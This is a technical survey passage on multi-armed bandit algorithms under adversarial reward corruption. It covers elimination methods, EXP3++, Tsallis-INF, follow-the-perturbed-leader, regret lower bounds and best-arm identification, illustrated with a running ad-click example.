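Against a weak adversary, elimination algorithms can reduce the corruption term in the regret from KC to C even when C is unknown. Hu and Chen present BARBAT as the solution to the problem Gupta and colleagues left open, but Liu and colleagues list two elimination algorithms from 2021 that had already achieved this reduction. One, by Junyan Liu, Shuai Li and Dapeng Li, is for cooperating learners and has regret of order C + K log²T/Δ. The other, CBARBAR by Xu and Li, has regret of order C + Σ log²T/Δ_i, essentially the same as BARBAT. The earlier version of the BARBAT paper does not cite CBARBAR. Some algorithms based on follow-the-regularised-leader also have a corruption term of order C, with only one factor of log T in their regret.

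BARBAR's bound holds with high probability on a single run, whereas the theorems for BARBAT and SAMBA concern expected regret. A platform that will run its learner only once may therefore prefer BARBAR's bound, even though its dependence on K makes it look weaker. BARBAT also still has regret of order log²T on uncorrupted data, because it has to re-examine every arm in every phase. Hu and Chen leave removing the extra logarithm as an open problem.

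Wang and colleagues proved that the factor K is unavoidable against a strong adversary, and the phase-based algorithms lose far more than KC. In the example with one arm that always gives reward 1 and nine that give 0, each bad arm gets about 12,500 of the 3.25 million rounds in BARBAR's fifth phase. A strong adversary sees when the learner has drawn a particular bad arm and can report a reward of 1 every time, for a total corruption of 12,500. A weak adversary would have to alter that arm's reward in all 3.25 million rounds. The bad arm now looks as good as the best one, so BARBAR plays it about 12.6 million times in the sixth phase and loses about 1,000 times the corruption. Repeating the attack in each later phase takes about the same amount of corruption and causes four times as much loss as in the phase before.

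## One algorithm for random and adversarial rewards

The bounds of elimination algorithms such as BARBAR are vacuous against fully adversarial rewards, while Exp3 has regret of order √T even when rewards are random and uncorrupted. An algorithm with a best-of-both-worlds guarantee has regret of order log T on random rewards and √T on adversarial ones, without needing the reward type as an input. The first such algorithms started from an algorithm for one setting and added a mechanism for the other. A later algorithm, Tsallis-INF, achieves both rates with a single simple rule.

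### Testing whether rewards are random

Bubeck and Slivkins (2012), in *The best of both worlds*, posed the problem and gave a first solution, an algorithm called SAO. It assumes at the start that rewards are random and watches for evidence to the contrary. Their simplified version for two arms has three phases, with c a number of order log T:

1. *Exploration.* The learner plays each arm with probability 1/2 until the importance-weighted averages of the two arms differ by at least 24c/√t in round t.
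2. *Exploitation.* Suppose exploration ends in round τ with arm 1 ahead. In each later round t, the learner plays arm 2 with probability τ/(2t) and arm 1 otherwise. After every round it checks whether the data still look random.
3. *Adversarial phase.* At the first failed check, the learner switches to Exp3.P, a version of Exp3 whose regret bound holds with high probability, and runs it until the end.

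One check requires arm 1's lead to stay between 8c/√τ and 40c/√τ. The lower limit detects when arm 1 has stopped being better. The upper limit is needed because the occasional plays of arm 2 add too much regret if arm 1's lead grows far beyond what exploration measured. Another check compares each arm's importance-weighted average with the plain average of its observed rewards. With random rewards, both estimate the same mean. If arm 2's rewards change over time, the two averages diverge, because most plays of arm 2 come early and the plain average mainly reflects those rounds.

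Exploration lasts order (log T)²/Δ² rounds and exploitation adds order τ log T plays of arm 2, so this version has regret of order log³T/Δ on random rewards. The full algorithm for K arms improves this to K log²T log K/Δ, and its adversarial bound is √(KT) log^{3/2}T log K. In the running example of ten ads and a million views, the adversarial bound is about 374,000 even without constants, though no learner can lose more than 100,000. The simplified version is also impractical, since exploration alone would last about 11 million views for two ads with click rates of 0.5 and 0.4 and c = log T. Bubeck and Slivkins describe their solution as a theoretical proof of concept.

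*An algorithm with nearly optimal pseudo-regret for both stochastic and adversarial bandits* (Auer and Chiang, 2016) removed most of the extra logarithms. Its algorithm, SAPO, is a form of elimination that keeps testing the arms it has dropped. To keep regret at log T/Δ, it can play such an arm only order log T/Δ² times in total. SAPO spreads these plays over test phases of different lengths, with order 1/Δ² plays in each. A phase detects a change in the arm with constant probability, but it also raises a false alarm with constant probability. The next phase is twice as long if there was no alarm and half as long if there was, so the learner samples the arm more densely after an alarm. SAPO switches to Exp3.P only after order log T alarms, which makes a false switch very unlikely.

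SAPO's regret is of order Σ log T/Δ on random rewards, which is optimal, and √(KT log T) on adversarial ones. Auer and Chiang prove the adversarial bound with K in place of √K and state that a better analysis gives √K. This bound covers only pseudo-regret. With small probability, SAPO may miss a change in the rewards and then lose a lot. On runs where it notices the change, it can beat every fixed arm, and in pseudo-regret those gains can offset the losses. The next section covers Auer and Chiang's proof that some weakness of this kind is unavoidable.

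Both algorithms need to know T in advance. Restarting them with ever longer horizons removes this requirement but brings back a log²T rate on random rewards. Both algorithms also switch to Exp3.P permanently. If corrupted data, such as a burst of fake clicks, triggers the switch, the learner's regret is of order √T even if every later click is genuine.

### Adding exploration to Exp3

Seldin and Slivkins (2014), in *One Practical Algorithm for Both Stochastic and Adversarial Bandits*, began from the adversarial side. Exp3 reduces an inferior arm's probability so quickly that the learner soon has too few plays to be sure of the ranking. Their algorithm, EXP3++, adds a small exploration probability for each arm, which depends on how far behind the arm appears to be. Seldin and Lugosi (2017), in *An Improved Parametrization and Analysis of the EXP3++ Algorithm*, use the following rule in round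 t:

1. Compute the Exp3 distribution ρ with learning rate ½√(ln K/(tK)).
2. For each arm, compute a cautious estimate Δ̂ of its gap, equal to the distance between its confidence interval and that of the arm that looks best, or zero if they overlap.
3. Set the arm's exploration probability ε to the smallest of 1/(2K), ½√(ln K/(tK)) and 256 ln t/(tΔ̂²).
4. Play the arm with probability (1 − Σε)ρ + ε, where the sum runs over all arms.

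The second number in step 3 preserves the adversarial guarantee. Summed over arms and rounds, exploration at that rate adds at most √(KT ln K) to the regret, and the total bound is 4√(KT ln K), twice that of Exp3. The third number gives the logarithmic rate. Summing ln t/(tΔ²) over the rounds shows that an inferior arm is played on the order of log²T/Δ² times, so the regret is of order Σ log²T/Δ.

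EXP3++ never switches modes and does not need T, but its regret bound for random rewards has an extra logarithm. The 2014 bound had two extra logarithms and an additive constant of order Δe^{1/Δ²}, which exceeds 10⁴² for a gap of 0.1. The 2017 bound replaces that constant with a term of order K/Δ³ for each inferior arm, up to logarithms. In the example, these terms add up to 90,000, as much as picking ads at random would lose. Because of the constant 256, the third number in step 3 becomes the smallest only after about ten trillion views, so over a million views the algorithm behaves like Exp3 with a little uniform exploration.

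The 2017 version has a smaller bound partly because it estimates gaps from plain averages instead of importance-weighted ones, but this also makes it somewhat less robust. Seldin and Slivkins had shown that the 2014 version keeps its logarithmic guarantee when contamination reduces the gap by no more than half on average. The 2017 version has only the adversarial guarantee in that case.

### Why the penalty matters

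Exp3 belongs to a family of methods called follow-the-regularised-leader, or FTRL. An FTRL learner keeps a total L̂ of importance-weighted loss estimates for each arm. In each round it picks the distribution x that minimises

Σ_i L̂_i x_i + penalty(x)/η

where η is the learning rate. Without the penalty, the learner would put all its probability on the arm with the lowest estimated loss. The penalty is smallest when the probabilities are equal, so it keeps them spread out. Exp3 uses the entropy penalty Σ x ln x. Wei and Luo in 2018 used the *log barrier*, −Σ ln x, which grows without limit as any probability approaches zero.

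The choice of penalty determines how quickly the probability of an inferior arm falls as its estimated loss grows. Zimmert and Seldin explain that, to have regret of order log T/Δ, the learner should play an inferior arm with probability of order 1/(Δ²t) in round t. Playing the arm more often adds too much regret, and playing it less often makes the risk of misjudging the best arm too high. With a gap of 0.1, this probability is of order 0.0001 after a million rounds.

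After a million rounds with a gap of Δ = 0.1, an inferior arm has accumulated about 100,000 more loss than the best one. With η = 1/√t = 0.001, the entropy penalty gives it a probability of about e^{−100}, which is practically zero. The log barrier gives about 0.01, which is far too much. The penalty −4Σ√x gives about 4/(ηΔt + 2)², or 0.0004, which is the right order. This penalty gives the right order for every gap, whereas the other two would need a learning rate or penalty adjusted to the unknown gaps.

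The square-root penalty also works well for adversarial rewards. Audibert and Bubeck used it in 2009 to remove the factor √(ln K) from Exp3's regret bound. Bubeck (2019), in *Amazing progress in adversarially robust stochastic multi-armed bandits*, notes that replacing the square root with any power between 0 and 1 gives regret of order √(KT), and that the power 1/2 gives the best constant.

Zimmert and Seldin compare the resulting algorithms by how much each upper bound exceeds the best possible regret, up to constants:

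| Penalty | Algorithm | Excess on random rewards | Excess on adversarial rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| −Σ ln x | Wei and Luo's log-barrier method | factor K | factor √(log T) |
| −Σ √x | Tsallis-INF | none | none |
| Σ x ln x | EXP3++, 2017 version | factor log T | factor √(log K) |

Wei and Luo's algorithm was the first FTRL method to achieve regret with a single factor of log T on random rewards, but its constants appear to be very large. It sets its learning rate with a doubling scheme. Its adversarial bound has an extra logarithmic factor but grows with the square root of the best arm's total loss instead of √T, which helps when some arm has very little loss.

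### Tsallis-INF step by step

The square-root penalty is, up to constants, the Tsallis entropy with power 1/2, and INF stands for "implicitly normalized forecaster". Lee and Orabona (2025), in *A Best-of-Both-Worlds Proof for Tsallis-INF without Fenchel Conjugates*, give the algorithm in the following form for losses between 0 and 1. In round t, the learner:

1. Chooses the distribution x that minimises Σ_i L̂_i x_i − 4√t Σ_i √x_i.
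2. Draws an arm from x and observes its loss.
3. Divides that loss by the arm's probability and adds the result to the arm's total L̂. The other totals stay the same.

The learning rate is 1/√t because 4√t multiplies the penalty. Zimmert and Seldin use 2/√t. They call their method online mirror descent, but Lee and Orabona point out that it is strictly FTRL, since it weights all past losses equally.

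Setting the derivative in step 1 to zero gives a formula for the probabilities:

x_i = 4t/(L̂_i + ν)²

The number ν is the same for all arms, and the learner chooses it so that the probabilities add up to 1. The table shows three arms over two updates. The learner draws arm 1 in round 1 and arm 2 in round 2, and the loss is 1 both times.

| Round | Estimated total losses | ν | Probabilities | Arm drawn | Loss estimate added |
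|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 3.464 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 1 | 1/0.333 = 3 |
| 2 | 3, 0, 0 | 4.335 | 0.149, 0.426, 0.426 | 2 | 1/0.426 = 2.35 |
| 3 | 3, 2.35, 0 | 4.664 | 0.204, 0.244, 0.552 | | |

Arm 1's probability rises again in round 3, although its total has not changed, because arm 2 now looks nearly as bad. If arm 2's loss in round 2 had been 0, the totals would have stayed at 3, 0 and 0, but arm 1's probability would still have risen slightly, to 0.171, because the weight on the penalty grows with √t.

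The learner finds ν by Newton's method. Starting from the previous round's value, it repeatedly computes the probabilities x and adds √t(Σx − 1)/Σx^{3/2} to ν until the probabilities sum to close enough to 1. In round 2, three steps take ν from 3.464 to 4.097, 4.317 and then 4.335. The algorithm doesn't need to know T or C, and it has no separate exploration, tests or restarts.

### Proving both rates from one inequality

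Let x_{t,i} be the probability of playing arm i in round t. Lee and Orabona's proof starts from a standard inequality for FTRL that splits regret into two parts. One part comes from the penalty, whose weight rises by at most 4/√t in round t. This adds at most 4/√t times the sum of √x_{t,i} over all arms but one.

The other part of the regret comes from noise in the loss estimates. An estimate for arm i changes the distribution, and with this penalty the change adds at most a constant times x_{t,i}^{3/2} × estimate²/√t to the regret. The estimate is at most 1/x_{t,i} and is nonzero only with probability x_{t,i}, so its square is at most 1/x_{t,i} on average. The noise therefore adds at most a constant times √x_{t,i}/√t per arm, the same form as the penalty part. In Lee and Orabona's analysis, the constant is 12.

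The proof can leave one arm out of this sum as well. Subtracting the same number from every arm's loss estimate in a round does not change the distribution that the learner chooses. The proof subtracts the actual loss of some arm j in the rounds when the learner plays j. The noise from arm j is then at most of order 1 − x_{t,j}, which is the combined probability of the other arms, and their terms can absorb it. Together the two parts give

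regret ≤ Σ_t Σ_{i≠j} 16√(x_{t,i}/t)

on average, for any sequence of losses and any choice of j.

For adversarial rewards, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that the square roots of K − 1 probabilities add up to at most √(K − 1). The sum of 1/√t over T rounds is at most 2√T, so the regret is at most 32√((K − 1)T).

For random rewards, take j to be the best arm. The regret is then exactly Σ_t Σ_{i≠j} Δ_i x_{t,i}. Writing regret as twice itself minus itself, and using the inequality for the first part and the exact formula for the second, gives

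regret ≤ Σ_t Σ_{i≠j} (32√(x_{t,i}/t) − Δ_i x_{t,i})

Each bracket has a maximum because the linear term exceeds the square root once x is large enough. This maximum is 256/(Δ_i t), whatever probabilities the learner uses. Since the sum of 1/t is at most 1 + ln T, the regret is at most 256 Σ (1 + ln T)/Δ_i.

The proof works even though the loss estimates are inaccurate. Zimmert and Seldin point out that when an inferior arm has probability 1/(Δ²t), the noise in its estimated total is as large as the difference the learner is trying to detect. Standard concentration inequalities fail at that noise level, which is why EXP3++ needed extra exploration. The argument above avoids this problem by bounding regret in terms of itself. If the learner played inferior arms often enough to have regret of order √T, the regret given by the exact formula would exceed the inequality's upper bound.

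Lee and Orabona chose a short proof over good constants, and in the running example their bounds are 96,000 for adversarial rewards and about 341,000 for random ones. Zimmert and Seldin's longer proof, for their learning rate of 2/√t, gives about 12,650 for adversarial rewards and 6,130 for random ones. Their bound for random rewards is below the roughly 7,700 that plain elimination loses on clean data. Their bound for adversarial rewards is higher than Exp3's 6,790, because for ten arms the better constant in Exp3's bound outweighs its factor of √(ln K).

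Zimmert and Seldin reduce the constants further with a different loss estimate. For the arm it played, the learner subtracts 1/2 from the loss, divides the result by the arm's probability, and adds 1/2 back. Arms it did not play get an estimate of 1/2 instead of 0. In round 2 of the table, the estimate for arm 2 would be 0.5/0.426 + 0.5, about 1.67 instead of 2.35. The estimate is still correct on average but varies less. They use it only for arms whose probability is at least 16/t, because for rarer arms the estimate could be too negative for the proof to work. With learning rate 4/√t, this estimate brings the bound for the random case within a factor of 2 of the Lai–Robbins limit as T grows, when the means are close to 1/2.

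### The same proof with corrupted rewards

Under corruption, the pseudo-regret R in observed rewards no longer equals the regret in true rewards, S = Σ_t Σ_i Δ_i x_{t,i}, which is the gap-weighted number of plays of inferior arms. The self-bounding condition still relates the two by requiring R ≥ S − B. For a corruption budget of C, it holds with B = 2C.

Let L = Σ (1 + ln T)/Δ_i, summed over the inferior arms. Each term √(x_{t,i}/t) is the product of √(Δ_i x_{t,i}) and √(1/(Δ_i t)), so by Cauchy–Schwarz their sum is at most √(SL). The inequality from the last proof then becomes R ≤ 16√(SL). Since S is at most R + B,

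R² ≤ 256 L (R + B)

Solving this quadratic inequality gives

R ≤ 128L + √((128L)² + 256LB) ≤ 256L + 16√(LB)

When B = 0, this is the bound for random rewards, with the same constant. For a corruption budget of C, the last term is 16√(2LC). Zimmert and Seldin obtain a bound of the same form, with smaller constants, by subtracting a multiple λ of the self-bounding inequality and choosing the best λ.

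The term 16√(LB) is at most 64L + B, so R is at most of order L + C. The true-reward regret S exceeds R by at most B, so it is also of order L + C, consistent with the lower bound from the swapping example. The algorithm achieves this without knowing C, but the proof covers only weak adversaries.

In the example with a budget of 1,000, Zimmert and Seldin's constants give an observed-reward regret of at most about 8,130 and a true-reward regret of at most about 10,130. Widened elimination, given the correct budget, loses about 45,800 under the attack described earlier. With a budget of 10,000, the adversarial bound of 12,650 is smaller than the bound that depends on C, and the true-reward regret is at most about 32,650. The square-root dependence on C hardly matters here, since the adversarial bound becomes the smaller one at a budget of about 3,300.

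All of these bounds are on averages. A single run can go much worse if the learner draws a rare arm at an unlucky moment, because a loss of 1 on an arm with probability 0.001 adds 1,000 to that arm's estimated total loss.

### Learning from comparisons

In a *dueling bandit* problem, the learner chooses two arms and finds out only which one won, without a score for either. In the version Zimmert and Seldin study, each arm has a utility u between 0 and 1, and arm i beats arm k with probability (1 + u_i − u_k)/2. Regret measures how far the utilities of both chosen arms fall short of the best arm's utility.

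Ailon and colleagues proposed in 2014 to run two bandit algorithms against each other. One picks the first arm and the other picks the second, and each receives a loss of 1 when its arm loses. The first algorithm's rewards do not have fixed means, because its chance of winning depends on which arm the second algorithm picks. But the difference between the winning probabilities of any two arms is the same against every opponent. For example, it is 0.05 for arms with utilities 0.5 and 0.4. This fits Wei and Luo's model, in which the gaps are fixed but the means can change. UCB and Thompson sampling can have nearly linear regret in that model. Two copies of Tsallis-INF have regret of order Σ log T/Δ when one arm is best, and √(KT) when an adversary chooses the utilities.

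### More than one best arm

The proof for random rewards can leave only one arm out of the sum. Suppose two of the ten ads tie for the best click rate, 0.5. The second one has a gap of 0, so no linear term offsets its square root. If the learner splits its views equally between the two, the second ad adds about 22,600 to the bound over a million views, and this amount grows with √T even though the learner loses nothing by showing that ad.

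Zimmert and Seldin therefore assumed a unique best arm. The assumption applies only to the rewards before corruption, so the adversary may create ties. Their experiments suggested that ties don't hurt performance, and they conjectured that a better proof would remove the assumption. Ito removed it for Tsallis-INF in 2021, and Jin, Liu and Luo removed it for a broader family of penalties in 2023. Both proofs split up the regret in more complicated ways.

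*Last-Iterate Analyses of FTRL with the 1/2-Tsallis Entropy in Stochastic Bandits* (Zhan, Han and Zhang, 2026) gives another proof that allows ties and also studies the loss in individual rounds. A bound on total regret does not guarantee a small loss in any particular round. An algorithm that picked arms at random in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and played the best arm otherwise, would have regret of order log T but would perform badly in each of those rounds. The loss in the final round matters to a platform that plans to stop learning at a fixed date and keep the final probabilities.

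Zhan and colleagues prove that under random rewards the expected probability of choosing each inferior arm in round t is of order 1/t. Summing over rounds again gives logarithmic regret. When the best arm is unique, they also prove a matching lower bound, so no analysis of this algorithm can improve the rate. However, their constant grows with K⁴log⁴(2K)/Δ⁸, which is about 80 trillion in the example, so the bound is too large to be useful for a million views. The theorem covers learning rates α/√t with α below 1, which excludes the 2/√t that Zimmert and Seldin used.

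The difficulty is again the noise in the estimates. When an arm is played with probability of order 1/t, a single loss adds order t to its estimated total, enough to cancel its accumulated lead or deficit. With several best arms, the one with the lowest estimated loss can also change from round to round, so the proof has to follow the lowest total among them instead of the total of one fixed arm.

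### Random perturbations in place of a penalty

*Follow-the-perturbed-leader* (FTPL) uses the same loss estimates as FTRL but randomizes its choices by adding noise to the estimates. In each round it draws a random number r_i for each arm i and plays the arm with the lowest L̂_i − r_i/η, so it doesn't have to compute a distribution over arms. In round 3 of the three-arm example, the estimated losses are 3, 2.35 and 0, and 1/η is √3, about 1.73. If the draws are 2.5, 0.3 and 0.4, the three values are −1.33, 1.83 and −0.69, and the learner plays arm 1 even though it has the highest estimated loss.

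The noise distribution plays the role of the penalty. *Adaptive Learning Rates with Surrogate Probability for Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader* (Lee, Honda and colleagues, 2026) uses a Pareto distribution, in which the noise r exceeds z with probability 1/(1 + z)^α. An arm whose estimated loss is D above the leader's then catches up with probability about 1/(1 + ηD)^α. For α = 2, this probability falls roughly as 1/D² when D is large, as in Tsallis-INF. Earlier best-of-both-worlds proofs for Pareto noise covered only α = 2.

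Importance weighting divides the loss by the probability of the arm played, which FTPL never computes. In 2016, Neu and Bartók proposed that, after playing an arm, the learner keep drawing new sets of noise until the same arm would win again. The number of sets it needs is, on average, one over the arm's probability, so it can multiply the loss by this number. Rarely played arms need many sets but seldom come up, so the learner draws K sets per round on average. Lee and colleagues use a faster variant that skips draws that cannot succeed and stops after at most K log t attempts. Stopping early makes the estimates slightly wrong but adds at most order log T to the regret.

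Their main contribution is a learning rate that adapts to the data. Recent FTRL algorithms choose η in each round so that the penalty and the noise in the estimates contribute about equally to the regret, which requires knowing the arms' probabilities. Lee and colleagues replace each probability with an upper bound that is easy to compute, the smaller of 1/(1 + ηD)^α and one over the arm's rank. The rank gives a valid bound because an arm is no more likely to be chosen than any arm ranked above it, so the third arm's probability, for example, is at most 1/3. The bounds needed to set the next learning rate depend on that rate, so the algorithm computes them with the previous rate, which changes them by at most a factor of 2.

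With this learning rate, FTPL has a best-of-both-worlds guarantee for every α above 1. The guarantee holds under the self-bounding condition, which covers corrupted rewards, but it still assumes a unique best arm. In an ordinary bandit problem, FTPL saves little computation over Tsallis-INF, which needs only a few Newton steps per round. It saves more over recent FTRL methods that combine several penalties, because those may have to solve a full optimisation problem in every round.

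## Comparing the guarantees, and what no algorithm can achieve

Most of the algorithms described so far have regret of order Σ log T/Δ on clean data, and they differ mainly in what corruption adds to it. The table gives their bounds for the running example of ten ads, a million views and gaps of 0.1. Each entry is the clean rate, about 1,240, plus the algorithm's corruption term, ignoring constants and extra logarithms. Always showing a wrong ad loses 100,000 clicks, so an entry above that guarantees nothing.

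| Algorithm | Needs to know C | Corruption term | C = 0 | C = 1,000 | C = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer elimination | no | KC Σ 1/Δ | 1,240 | 901,000 | 9,000,000 |
| Widened elimination | yes | KC | 1,240 | 11,200 | 101,000 |
| Elimination with longer phases | yes | C | 1,240 | 2,240 | 11,200 |
| BARBAR | no | KC | 1,240 | 11,200 | 101,000 |
| BARBAT | no | C | 1,240 | 2,240 | 11,200 |
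| SAMBA | no | C/Δ | 1,380 | 11,400 | 101,000 |
| Tsallis-INF, observed rewards | no | √(C Σ log T/Δ) | 1,240 | 2,360 | 3,160 |
| Tsallis-INF, true rewards | no | the same, plus C | 1,240 | 3,360 | 13,200 |

For Tsallis-INF at C = 10,000, the table uses √(KT), or 3,160, because the corruption formula gives a larger number, 4,770.

The multi-layer bound exceeds 100,000 once the corruption budget C passes about 110, and BARBAR's bound does so once C passes about 9,900. A bound whose corruption term is just C stays informative until C reaches nearly 99,000. These thresholds are as useful as the entries, since a platform seldom knows its C but can often judge whether it is more likely to be 100 or 10,000.

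Including the omitted logarithms changes the ranking on clean data. With δ = 0.01, the first column becomes about 25,800 for the multi-layer algorithm, 11,900 for BARBAR and 21,100 for BARBAT, and stays at 1,240 for Tsallis-INF.

Constants also matter. With the constants of Zimmert and Seldin, the observed-reward bound for Tsallis-INF at C = 1,000 is about 8,130 instead of 2,360. Widened elimination loses about 45,800 clicks under the attack described earlier, four times its entry in the table. The table therefore compares how the bounds grow, but it is a poor forecast of lost clicks.

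### Linear and square-root dependence on C

Every algorithm has a true-reward regret of order C on some problem, yet the corruption term for Tsallis-INF in observed rewards grows only with √C. Lykouris and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order C that applies to observed rewards. The three results are compatible because they concern different kinds of regret:

| Regret | Unavoidable effect of corruption | Algorithms affected |
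|---|---|---|
| Average, true rewards | order C | all, even if they know C |
| Pseudo-regret, observed rewards | order √(CK/Δ), up to a limit of √(KT) | all |
| Single run, observed rewards | order C, with a probability that does not shrink as T grows | those with pseudo-regret of order log T/Δ on clean data |

The second row comes from *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems* (Ito, 2021). There, the adversary hides part of the best arm's lead. In the running example with a budget of 1,000, it would hide enough of the best ad's clicks to cut the lead from 0.1 to about 0.032. With K = 10 ads, a learner needs on the order of K divided by the square of the lead, or 10,000 views, to detect it. Keeping the lead this small for 10,000 views uses about 680 of the budget. A learner that picks ads at random during this time shows inferior ads 9,000 times. Each of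 those views loses 0.032 clicks in observed rewards and 0.1 in true rewards, for totals of about 285 and 900.

Regret in observed rewards is largest when the adversary shrinks the lead to a size that the learner would detect just as the budget runs out. The remaining lead is then √(KΔ/C), and the regret is of order K divided by it, which is √(CK/Δ), or 316 here. If the adversary hides the whole lead, the ads are equally good in observed rewards, so choosing among them adds no regret. If it hides only a tenth, the budget lasts for 100,000 views, but the learner finds the best ad after about 1,200. Its regret is then of order K/0.09, or 110, compared with 100 on clean data.

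For gaps below 1/4 and at least four arms, Ito's lower bound is K/Δ + √(CK/Δ), or √(KT) if that is smaller. The upper bound for Tsallis-INF has the same form but with K log T in place of K, so the bounds differ by at most a logarithmic factor. Ito conjectures that the upper bound is tight, at least for algorithms that do reasonably well on every random problem, a condition like the one in the Lai–Robbins theorem.

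Masoudian and Seldin narrowed the gap in 2021 by lowering the upper bound. As Ito reports their result, the logarithm in the clean term becomes log((K − 1)T/(Σ 1/Δ)²) and the one in the corruption term becomes log((K − 1)T/(C Σ 1/Δ)), with both kept at 1 or more. In the example at C = 1,000, this lowers the bound from 2,360 to about 1,280. The second logarithm shrinks as C grows. When C reaches 100,000, enough to hide the best arm's lead in every round, the corruption term equals √((K − 1)T), so the bound meets the adversarial rate without a jump.

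As with Tsallis-INF, a square-root bound on regret in observed rewards implies a bound in true rewards with a corruption term of order C. The converse fails because a true-reward bound of that kind implies only a corruption term of order C in observed rewards. Ito therefore considers the square-root bound stronger.

### The same question with full feedback

Ito determines, up to constants, the best possible pseudo-regret for a learner that sees the rewards of all N options in every round. Measured in observed rewards, it is of order log N/Δ + √(C log N/Δ), or √(T log N) if that is smaller. Measured in true rewards, the corruption term is again of order C.

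Two versions of Hedge, which is Exp3 without the importance weighting that bandit feedback requires, achieve this bound. One uses a learning rate proportional to 1/√t. The other sets its learning rate from the sum, over past rounds, of the variance of the losses under its own distribution over the options. Each round's variance is at most 1 − p, where p is the probability of the best option, so it approaches zero as the learner settles on that option.

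The proof for the second algorithm uses the self-bounding condition in the same way as the proof for Tsallis-INF under corruption. The algorithm's regret R is at most on the order of √(log N × Σ(1 − p)) plus a small term, and the condition bounds Σ(1 − p) by (R + C)/Δ. Solving for R gives the result.

With ten options, a million rounds, a gap of 0.1 and a self-bounding constant of 1,000, Ito's constants give a regret of at most about 980 for the second algorithm. For the first algorithm, they give a gap-dependent bound of 3,820, which is larger than the bound of 2,150 that holds for it on any sequence of losses. Its gap-dependent bound becomes the smaller of the two only after about 3.2 million rounds.

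Ito argues that the square-root bound is the first theoretical evidence that these algorithms withstand corruption better than *follow the leader*, which always picks the option with the lowest total loss so far.

### Low regret on clean data and large losses on single runs

Lykouris and colleagues adapted their lower bound for single runs from an argument of Auer and Chiang about adversarial rewards. It applies to any algorithm whose pseudo-regret is at most c log T/Δ on every random problem with two arms, for some constant c. The proof compares two problems:

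1. In the clean problem, arm 1 has mean 1/2 − Δ and arm 2 has mean 1/2. The algorithm plays arm 1 at most c log T/Δ² times on average.
2. Divide the rounds into intervals, each twice as long as all the earlier ones together. There are order log T intervals to share those plays, so in at least one of them the average number of plays of arm 1 does not grow with T. Call this interval C to 3C.
3. In the corrupted problem, arm 1 really has mean 1/2 + Δ, so it is the better arm. The adversary lowers its mean to 1/2 − Δ for the first C rounds and then stops.
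4. Until round C the learner's data look the same in both problems. From C to 3C it tries arm 1 only a few times, and with some fixed probability those rewards look as bad as they did before. The learner then keeps playing arm 2.

Suppose Δ = 0.1 and C = 1,000, and a learner plays arm 2 throughout. In the first 1,000 rounds, while arm 1 looks worse, the learner earns about 100 more than arm 1 would have. In the next 2,000 rounds it earns about 200 less, so its observed-reward regret is about 100 and will not shrink much afterwards. In general, this regret is of order ΔC.

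In other runs, the learner notices soon after round 1,000 that arm 1 has improved, switches to it, and keeps its early gain, so its regret is about −100. Pseudo-regret averages over both kinds of run, so it can stay at order √C even though regret is of order C in some runs. The lower bound applies even when the learner knows that the corruption is either zero or exactly C.

The theorem is mainly about growth rates. It shows that some C between two chosen powers of T is harmful, without identifying which, and the probability of a bad run depends heavily on the gap Δ. For Δ = 0.1, even an algorithm at the Lai–Robbins limit plays arm 1 about 55 times in the critical interval. The proof allows for the least favourable rewards over twice as many plays, so the probability it guarantees is below 10⁻¹⁹. The probability is higher for a typical sequence of 22 clicks in 55 showings, which an ad with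 a click rate of 0.6 produces about 1% as often as an ad with a rate of 0.4.

Lykouris and colleagues extend the argument to algorithms that explore more on clean data, with clean pseudo-regret of order (log T)^(1+α)/Δ for any α below 1. For any ε below 1, some corrupted problem still gives these algorithms an expected regret of nearly T^ε, if runs with negative regret count as zero. The result does not extend to log²T, because the SAO algorithm of Bubeck and Slivkins has clean pseudo-regret of about that order and expected regret of order √T, up to logarithms, on adversarial rewards.

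If ε is above 1/2, the loss exceeds √T. This explains why a best-of-both-worlds guarantee with an optimal log T rate can cover only pseudo-regret. According to Zimmert and Seldin, Auer and Chiang showed that an algorithm with the optimal rate on random rewards cannot also have the optimal high-probability bound on adversarial rewards.

Auer and Chiang also show that such algorithms cannot achieve expected regret of order √T, even up to logarithmic factors, when the adversary is adaptive. Expected regret compares each run with the arm that did best in that run. When the learner notices that arm 1 has improved, an adaptive adversary can end the improvement immediately. Arm 2 then remains the best arm, the learner gains nothing over it, and no run has negative regret to offset the bad runs. If the adversary instead fixes all the rewards in advance, expected regret and pseudo-regret are equal,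 so the √(KT) guarantee of Tsallis-INF covers both.

### Finding the best arm

Some platforms run a test of fixed length and then keep one ad, so they care more about the probability of choosing the wrong ad than about clicks lost during the test. This problem is called *best-arm identification*. When rewards are adversarial, a learner that picks arms uniformly at random has the optimal error rate. But in *Best of both worlds*, Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and colleagues (2026; first appeared in 2018) prove that a learner that is robust to adversarial rewards can have the optimal rate on only some of the problems with random rewards.

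For example, suppose two ads have click rates of 0.50 and 0.49 and eight others have rates of 0.10. A learner that assumes the data are random drops the eight early and gives each of the top two about half of the views. A uniform learner gives every ad a tenth of the views, so it has only a fifth as much data for comparing the top two, which is the only difficult comparison. But if one of the eight starts getting a click on every view halfway through, its average over the whole test is 0.55, which makes it the best ad, and a learner that has dropped it can't detect the change. When all the inferior ads are equally far behind, as in the running example, uniform sampling wastes far fewer views, so robustness should require little extra data.

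Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues define a complexity measure for random problems, H_BOB, which gives a lower bound on the error rate of any learner that must also be robust to adversarial rewards. Their parameter-free algorithm has an error probability that matches this bound up to logarithmic factors. A regret guarantee such as Tsallis-INF's therefore shouldn't be read as a guarantee about which ad to keep at the end of a test.

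### Not knowing C

A learner that doesn't know C need not have a larger corruption term against a weak adversary, and BARBAT and Tsallis-INF are examples. But the term does grow when the adversary is strong, because a small amount of corruption is enough to deceive a learner that rarely plays inferior arms.

In the running example, a learner with a clean regret of only 1,240 shows each inferior ad about 1,400 times. If one of those ads really has a click rate of 0.6, a strong adversary can make it look like the other inferior ads by hiding a third of its clicks, which takes about 280 units of corruption. The platform then settles on an ad with a click rate of 0.5 and loses nearly 100,000 clicks.

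More generally, if a learner does not know C and has regret R on clean data, a strong adversary with a budget of order R can make its regret proportional to T. The learner can withstand a larger budget only by exploring more on clean data.

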